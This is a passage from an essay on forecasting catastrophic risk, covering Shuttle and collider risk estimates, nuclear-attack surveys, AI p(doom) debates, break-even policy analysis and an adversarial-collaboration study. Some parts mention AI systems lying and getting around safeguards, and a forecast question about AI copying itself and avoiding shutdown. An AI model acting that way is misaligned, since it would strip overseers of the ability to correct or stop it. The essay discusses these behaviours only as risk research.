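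Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. After the Shuttle had operated for 30 years, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the resulting risk of disaster on the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report on collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a disaster was only about 7%. Either NASA was lucky or the model, which analysts built after both accidents, exaggerates the early danger.

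Hamlin found that the risk of losing a Shuttle crew hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It dropped sharply after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix, but it also rose at times. In 1998, the year of NASA's most optimistic estimate since Challenger, the risk increased by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. Foam damage destroyed Columbia in 2003.

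Rockets are generally most dangerous when new. In data that Benjamin and colleagues gathered on 19 launch systems, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk models usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed its early faults. Engineers typically halved the risk in about 40 flights by fixing each fault as it appeared, which would be impossible with a catastrophe that left no survivors.

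### Particle colliders

Physicists judging the safety of a particle collider had no earlier accidents to count, but they could look for similar collisions in nature. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter it touched into strange matter until it had converted the whole planet.

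Cosmic rays, fast-moving particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions produced killer strangelets, the Moon should not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers should see stars being destroyed.

This argument gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Suppose natural collisions on the Moon amount to 100,000 full runs of the collider. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a catastrophe, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival can't rule out a risk of that size. Its survival is also consistent with a risk of zero, which current physics implies.

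*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the bounds that two groups of physicists had calculated on the risk of catastrophe from RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The group that used the Moon's survival got bounds from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave. The group that used the rate at which stars explode got a main bound of 1 in 50 million. Evidence from distant stars is less subject to an observer-selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if strangelets had destroyed those stars.

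Kent objected to how the physicists had used their bounds, though he did not dispute the theoretical case that killer strangelets are very unlikely to exist. The group that studied stars claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years, and at a risk of 1 in 50 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. In its first draft, the Moon group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such reassurances after Kent complained, but he understood that the US government had already approved the experiments, based partly on the original draft.

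Kent also multiplied the bound by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 6 billion, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is the ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, though the leader of the group that had studied stars called it "absurd".

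Kent's point was that anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to accept a risk equivalent to 120 deaths on average. He was not estimating the actual risk from RHIC, which might be zero. Adding the theoretical argument helps less than it might seem to, because the bounds depend on some of the same theory, and an error in it could weaken both. RHIC's years of operation without a catastrophe don't settle the matter, because that outcome was almost certain whether the risk was 1 in 50 million or zero.

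Some well-known probabilities were not based on any calculation. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent points out that the wartime report on the danger contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

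### A nuclear attack within ten years

Security experts estimating the risk of nuclear terrorism or war have no component records or natural experiments to use. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, surveyed experts around the world for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 16.4% within five years and 29.2% within ten, as CBS News reported. A few high answers probably raised the averages, since the median for five years was only 10%, according to Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005).

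The ten years ended in 2015 without a nuclear attack. Like the longer record without a nuclear war, this is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The experts' average implied a 71% chance of no attack, while a skeptic who put the chance of an attack at 1% would have given no attack a 99% chance, so the likelihood ratio favors the skeptic by only about 1.4. Someone who had thought the experts and the skeptic equally likely to be right should now give the skeptic a 58% chance.

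An estimate like this takes a very long time to refute. If the risk of a nuclear attack were 29% in every decade, the chance of having no attack would fall below 5% only after about nine decades. The Shuttle's record discredited management's estimate much faster, because there were 135 flights and the estimate was so extreme that two losses were enough.

Higher estimates over shorter periods are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years, and favored an estimate about ten times lower. If the annual risk had stayed at 20%, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion would have been only about 1%. But Garwin's forecast covered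 only the next year and gave an 80% chance of no explosion.

People also misread the Lugar survey before its forecast periods had ended. A writer on Arms Control Wonk suggested in 2009 that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. The writer was treating a probability well below 50% as a prediction that the event would happen. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's (2024) catalogue of how writers used the survey includes a news post that reported a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade. The post's writer probably used the survey's combined figure for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

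As with Apollo, the warning may have affected the outcome. Lugar used the survey to argue for spending more on keeping weapons and nuclear material secure. If such efforts prevented an attack, the experts could have been right about the danger in 2005. We can't tell whether that happened or the danger was always small.

### What the estimates were useful for

The Reactor Safety Study was more useful for finding weak points than for calculating the total risk. It found that the largest contributor to the chance of a core melting in pressurized-water reactors was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The affected plants had addressed the problem by the time of the 1978 review. The fix did not depend on whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000. If analysts underestimate the probability of every path to an accident by the same factor, they will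 still rank the paths correctly even though their total is wrong.

The study had also found that small coolant leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not paying enough attention to these dangers. Six months later, a malfunction at Three Mile Island made a reactor shut down, and a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the accident revived interest in the study. The NRC had rightly stopped trusting the study's estimate of total risk, but it had been slow to use the more reliable findings on where accidents might start.

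Rankings can be wrong too. Before the Shuttle accidents, NASA knew that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam could damage the spacecraft, but it greatly underestimated both dangers. Mainly for this reason, Benjamin and colleagues estimate, even a detailed risk analysis just before Challenger would have understated the total risk by a factor of about five. It would still have been far more accurate than management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA later used its risk model to help decide which upgrades to make and whether to fly particular missions, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*.

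These methods depended on data that analysts of nuclear war and AI mostly lack. Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves failed, and Feynman could count thousands of rocket launches. An analyst of nuclear war can count false alarms, but has no record of how often leaders would order a counterattack if they believed missiles were on their way. AI researchers can measure how often current models misbehave in tests, but not how often systems more capable than any human would do so in the real world. Unlike pumps and valves, governments, terrorists and perhaps AI systems can also change their behavior in response to a safety measure.

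When there is too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts still use the trees to map how an accident could happen, state the limits of what they know, and resist pressure to give a more precise number when they can only set an upper or lower bound. For nuclear war or AI, such a map could show where one safeguard would block several routes to catastrophe, even if nobody could calculate the chance of any of them.

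## Should public policy rest on such a number?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI without failure records like those Rasmussen's team and Feynman could use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base those decisions on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. They write that a forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic can offer only past cases, a theory or personal judgment.

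Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases, and choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids by combining past cases with theory. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests.

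Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. They think that we can't learn from the industrial revolution or the extinction of other animals whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and that no theory predicts either. That leaves judgment, and they call probabilities based on judgment alone "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Defenders of such numbers reply that forecasters have done well on events that looked unique. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. The rising number was more informative than Biden's phrase. But these forecasters could draw on Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine and on reports of troops gathering at the border, and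 nobody forecasting extinction through AI has such direct evidence.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private companies using forecasts of extinction, but they hold governments to a stricter standard because governments can force people to comply. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would mostly burden the people and companies who benefit from such models. They could fairly ask for a reason, and they couldn't check one that was based only on a median expert estimate of, say, 3%.

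This is a good argument against a policy supported only by a number. Carlsmith's estimate is different because he published a six-step argument with it, and anyone who would lose from a restriction can dispute a step. The probability of each step is still a judgment, but governments also rely on judgment when they set interest rates or go to war. Relying on judgment is easier to defend for interest rates, because economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation for decades and can check their accuracy.

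Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, criticizes forecasts of doom more broadly, including those about population and climate. He borrows a phrase from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics and calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris". The concern is that once experts turn a decision into a calculation, people who can't do the calculation lose their say, even if the decision is about values and will change their lives. Recht also objects that AI companies are trying to build the systems the forecasts describe, so he thinks the forecasts should be read as plans.

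Leaving the numbers out can also exclude people from a debate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that speakers at congressional hearings assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. If they did, listeners could work out where the speakers disagree. In one of the Institute's later studies, a group of skeptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and a worried group put it at 25%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. They disagreed about what would happen next, which listeners could not have learned if the groups had only called the risk "speculative" or "serious".

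Karger accepts that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and easier to trust an analyst who can explain how something might happen. He also admits that nobody knows how to get good estimates of very low probabilities from people. His argument supports publishing the estimates so that people can debate them, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that governments should act on them.

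### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear that the change will be terrible. Within the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but forecasts of extinction can't be corrected this way.

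They also expect published medians to influence later forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, a sensible participant would start from the last tournament's results. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything new about AI.

These biases are plausible, but others could push estimates down. AI researchers' careers depend on their work being acceptable, and forecasters have already underestimated AI's progress because they habitually expect slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, because specialists have often forecast worse in other fields. But in the tournament, the experts did better on the biggest surprises in AI.

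They leave aside the reasons for underestimation, partly because they find them less persuasive but mostly because of where they place the burden of proof. In their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their probabilities. Governments don't always make this choice. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

Deciding who bears the burden of proof also doesn't determine how large the risk is. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can know that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction. That claim compares two probabilities of the kind they consider too unreliable to use. They may have good arguments, but a government would have to judge them without past cases or a theory, just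 as it would for the opposite claim.

### Would words be better?

Advisers who stopped using numbers would still have to describe risks in words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue that foreign-policy debates would be more informative if people added numerical probabilities. They recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro about a 30% chance of success, but in their report they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

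To measure how much information forecasts lose when they are put into words, the researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a US intelligence agency's tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to a coarser scale and compared its Brier score before and after. For example, with three equal categories, which roughly match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. The table shows how much the median score worsened.

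| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories (like "we judge that…") | 22.1% worse | 141.7% worse |
| Three categories | 7.3% worse | 54.7% worse |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% worse | 10.2% worse |
| Seven official intelligence phrases, each with a defined range | 0.9% worse | 1.7% worse |

Vague words lose a lot of the information in forecasts, especially those of the best forecasters, but a set of seven phrases with defined ranges loses very little. The study therefore gives stronger support for being specific than for using exact percentages.

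It also has little bearing on extinction. The questions were about geopolitics, and people answered them an average of 76 days before they closed. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so it would include both the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction through AI and Hubinger's "more than 10%". Rounding only the forecasts in that category improved all forecasters' median score by 0.5% but made superforecasters' 32% worse. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events. That fits the superforecasters' results, but typical forecasters' small probabilities seem to have been too extreme. Neither group had to distinguish a 1% chance of an event within 75 years from a one-in-a-million chance.

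People can misread numbers as well as words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they would use that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, which would be about 0.015%. They conclude that experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

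Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin discussing how to regulate AI or prevent it from killing people. Harford asks what the forecasts are for. Some people make predictions as small talk, and others do it for attention or a reputation. Even a sincere and accurate forecast can be about the wrong thing. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been exactly right, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

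A single probability leaves out what a government most needs to know, which is how the catastrophe might happen. If two officials both say 10%, one may be thinking of an engineered virus and the other of an AI that escapes human control, and these call for different precautions. This is a reason to ask for scenarios as well as a probability. The probability is still needed because a description of how AI might escape control doesn't help a finance ministry decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion on preventing it.

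Some people who think the risk is large also dislike p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, opposes its use. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he denies that an essay of his encouraged using p(doom), saying that the essay was about fighting to change the odds of survival and never gave an absolute figure.

### Waiting for better evidence

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is very worried about extinction through AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she sympathizes with their view of policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors about a defendant's whereabouts even if they would help a perfectly rational juror. Scientists also ignore some good evidence, so that they can establish a set of facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand. She thinks that if governments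 relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

The disadvantage is that science can be slow. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, and scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach even a rough consensus. AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early that year slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some participants dropped out rather than risk being assigned to work without AI.

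Cotra therefore thinks that conservative standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", but she doesn't want to abandon them. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI systems lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, so she hopes a consensus can form quickly enough to support serious technical standards.

Her comparison with courts is imperfect. When a court acquits a guilty person for lack of evidence, the harm is usually limited, and society accepts it to protect the innocent. If a government waits too long for evidence about extinction, the harm is unlimited and there is no later chance to do better. Governments also have to choose a policy while the evidence accumulates, even if they choose to change nothing.

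### Giving a range

Policymakers can act on an imprecise probability instead of a single number. For example, they can put the risk between 0.01% and 1% without treating any value in that range as the best guess. This is more honest than a point estimate when the evidence is thin, but risk managers rarely do it. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 publications for a review and found that ordinary probabilities still predominate. They left imprecise probability out of their main comparison because it only partly fits the methods in common use.

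Policymakers need an extra rule to act on a range of probabilities. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.1%, and the estimated range is 0.01% to 1%. A cautious rule is to act only if the measure is worthwhile at every probability in the range. Under that rule the government does nothing, although the risk may be ten times the level that would justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice resembles this rule, since they want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This excludes any expensive measure that would be worthwhile only if the risk were high.

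A worst-case rule judges each option by its expected result at the least favorable probability in the range. Doing nothing has its worst expected result at 1%, so the government adopts the measure. But the decision then depends entirely on the top of the range, and anyone who can raise that to 20% can justify far more expensive measures. A compromise is to give each end of the range a weight, but equal weights produce 0.505%, which is another point estimate.

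Ranges can also lead people into inconsistent choices, as an example from the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of an event is between 10% and 80%, and a friend offers two bets on it:

- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A loses $5 on average if the chance is 80%, and bet B loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%, so someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will refuse both. But anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5, because one bet must win and the other must lose. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, since bet A is favorable below 60% and bet B above 40%.

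The usual defense is that people should consider the bets together, since the worst-case rule then accepts both. This is feasible for two bets from one friend but harder for a government, which decides on most safety measures separately, in different agencies and different years.

### Working backward from the cost

Break-even analysis doesn't require choosing a probability at the start. Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification* for regulators who can't calculate a rule's benefits. Regulators first ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. If they can't tell whether the benefits are that large, they should state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile and identify what information is missing. Sunstein calls this conditional justification.

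Sunstein's example is a US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost at least $546 million, but could calculate no more than $396 million in benefits on its main estimates. It went ahead because some benefits had no price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child. Sunstein reckons that the gap between the costs and the priced benefits was at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. Officials only had to decide whether the unpriced benefits together were worth at least that much, without putting an exact value on them.

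Regulators put a value on reducing the risk of death. If 100,000 people will each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death. Agencies therefore value preventing one death at about $9 million.

We can apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, by one-hundredth of whatever that risk is. With a lower value of $5 million per life, the measure breaks even when

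risk × 1/100 × 800 million × $5 million = $10 billion

which gives a risk of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. The table compares published estimates with this figure.

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Probability | Does the measure pay? |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates asked for "1 in X": extinction by 2100 | 0.000003% | No |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | No |
| Skeptics in the later study: extinction by 2100 | 0.1% | Yes |
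| Highest tournament estimate: catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: catastrophe by 2050 | 1% to 5% | Yes |
| College graduates asked for a percentage: extinction by 2100 | 2% | Yes |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | About 2% | Yes |
| AI experts: extinction by 2100 | 3% | Yes |
| Worried group in the later study: extinction by 2100 | 25% | Yes |

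The skeptics' and the worried group's probability estimates differ by a factor of 250, but both groups should support the measure if they accept the other assumptions. Whether superforecasters should support it depends on whether it protects people until 2030 or 2100, and for the college graduates the answer depends only on how the researchers asked the question.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor's techno-optimist, whose p(doom) is 0.015%, might support the measure. That estimate is below the break-even point for the catastrophe in the calculation, but extinction would kill ten times as many people, so its break-even point is only 0.0025%. A government that refused the measure would be acting as if the risk were below the break-even point or the measure didn't work, even if no one had stated a probability.

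Disagreements about the probability matter more for expensive measures. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would break even at a 2.5% probability of catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 would be too low to justify it. The estimates from the Institute's experts would justify it if AI progressed rapidly (5%) but not if it progressed slowly (1%). A government can therefore ignore most of the dispute over p(doom) when considering cheap precautions, but not when considering a halt to AI development.

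Break-even analysis still depends on a judgment about whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably set upper and lower limits for it. They may never think of the worst possibilities, as when regulators failed to anticipate that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. After approving similar projects for years without an accident, they may also conclude that the danger is negligible, as NASA wrongly did with its damaged booster seals. Farber worries that the method's simplicity will make these weak judgments look more reliable than they are.

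He also warns against asking only whether the risk is *probably* below the break-even point. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The risk is probably too low to justify the $10 billion measure, but the average risk is about 0.11%, more than four times the break-even point.

The result also depends on whose lives count. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would kill about 34 million Americans, so if the US government counted only their deaths, the break-even point would rise to about 0.6%. If we count the people who would never be born after an extinction, and there are a trillion of them, a 1 in 5 million chance of extinction would justify the $10 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of result, and compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness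 is reason enough to believe in God.

A measure can also pass the test without being the best use of the money. If the risk is 0.1%, spending the $10 billion would save 8,000 lives on average, at $1.25 million each. A government could save many more lives by spending the same amount on vaccines for poor countries.

The least certain part of the calculation may be the assumption that the measure reduces the risk by one-hundredth. It is easy to describe such a reduction ambiguously. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is correct for a fall of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Removing 0.1% *of* a 10% risk would lower it only to 9.99%, saving about 820,000 lives on average.

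If the $10 billion measure removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even point would rise from 0.025% to 2.5%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make extinction more likely, no probability of extinction is high enough to justify the restrictions. Policymakers therefore need to know how much each measure would change the risk, but most published estimates give only the risk itself. The MIT panel estimated risks with and without "pragmatic" measures, but it considered all the measures together, so policymakers can't tell from its figures which ones are worth paying for.

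## Can opponents agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds?

A government can choose cheap precautions without settling how large a risk is. Disagreement about the risk matters more for expensive ones, and evidence could in principle reduce it. Opponents can look for such evidence through adversarial collaboration, a term that *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute jointly design a test that could decide between their theories, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. They say beforehand what each result would mean, which makes a disappointing one harder to explain away.

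Robert Aumann proved that people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same priors, follow Bayes's rule and have common knowledge of one another's estimates. Such people might not need to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Disputes about AI risk are largely about priors, so the two sides need evidence from the world that would bring their estimates closer together.

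### The same evidence, two starting points

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. At the end of the study, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

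Suppose both sides then learn of an event that they agree is ten times as probable if the world is heading for such a catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who started at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or 71%. Someone who started at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832, which become 10 to 832, or 1.2%. They agree about what the evidence means, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208, because both were multiplied by ten.

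| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Worried person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 58 | 94% | 6.5% | 87 |
| 830 | 99.5% | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Reassuring evidence immediately narrows the gap, in percentage points, between the two sides' estimates. Alarming evidence widens the gap until the evidence is very strong. To reach 50%, the skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 830. Three results with a ratio of ten each would be enough if they were independent, but alarming reports about the same AI models are rarely independent of each other.

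Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on precautions, since expected losses depend on them. Odds show how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. If two people give every piece of evidence the same likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds will never shrink. It shrinks only if the skeptic finds an alarming result more surprising than the worried person does, and so raises their odds by a larger factor.

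### Scoring a possible crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. The Institute scored possible cruxes in two ways, one for a single person and one for a pair. Call the main question U (does AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and the possible crux C. Both scores use a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities *p* and *q* are:

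KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much someone's logarithmic score would improve, on average, if they moved from *q* to *p* and *p* was right. The value of information is the average improvement a person expects from learning the answer to C:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the value of information is

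0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

She could gain at most 0.217, by learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The question is therefore worth 2.1% of that maximum to her, which was about as good as the worried group's best questions.

Someone with a very low estimate can't expect the answer to any question to change it much. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of later moving to 1%, their current estimate would have to be at least 0.2%. One skeptic in the study noticed a similar inconsistency in their own forecast. They saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward, so they concluded it was too low and raised it tenfold.

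The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement is the divergence counted in both directions:

disagreement = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

This equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds, so it reflects both kinds of distance in the table above. Then

value of discrimination = disagreement now − average disagreement once the answer is known

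The average needs a probability for C, and the two people may not agree on one, so the Institute used the geometric mean of their odds. The answer should narrow their disagreement if the score is positive and widen it if the score is negative.

The answer to a single question could resolve almost all of a disagreement. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance, and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Waiting until 2030 would remove about 99% of their disagreement, because it is almost entirely about whether the growth will happen.

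If a person's beliefs are consistent, their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely they think each result is. They therefore cannot expect the test to move their estimate in a particular direction. If two such people agree on how likely each result is, the average gap between their estimates after the test will be at least as large as the gap now. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the results are.

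### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute designed its study partly to answer critics of the 2022 tournament, who thought participants had not had enough time or good enough opponents. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. They argued on an online forum and in one-on-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view before suggesting cruxes.

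They disagreed about existential catastrophe, a slightly broader category than extinction. It also included a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the growing response from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about AI.

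Opponents often finish an adversarial collaboration without agreeing. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their collaboration had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas the participants in the AI study could only predict how they would react to future events.

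Participants and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the Institute collected forecasts on 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of them and about an hour on four. The table shows group medians for some questions due to resolve by 2030. The Institute calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row don't represent any one person's forecasts.

| Question | Chance of "yes": worried / skeptics | Worried group's risk: if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk: if yes / if no |
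|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
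| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or a similarly famous one | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Todd's review of forecasts recorded that AI solved a problem of this kind in 2026. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but these forecasts suggest it should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. Faster economic growth in the United States and a law requiring tests of AI before release had no value as evidence to the median person in either group. People who cite such events as evidence for or against AI risk may be using evidence that neither side relies on much.

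### The best question they found

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. This was the best question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one worried participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

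Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair whose score was the median. They call the skeptic Blake and the worried participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
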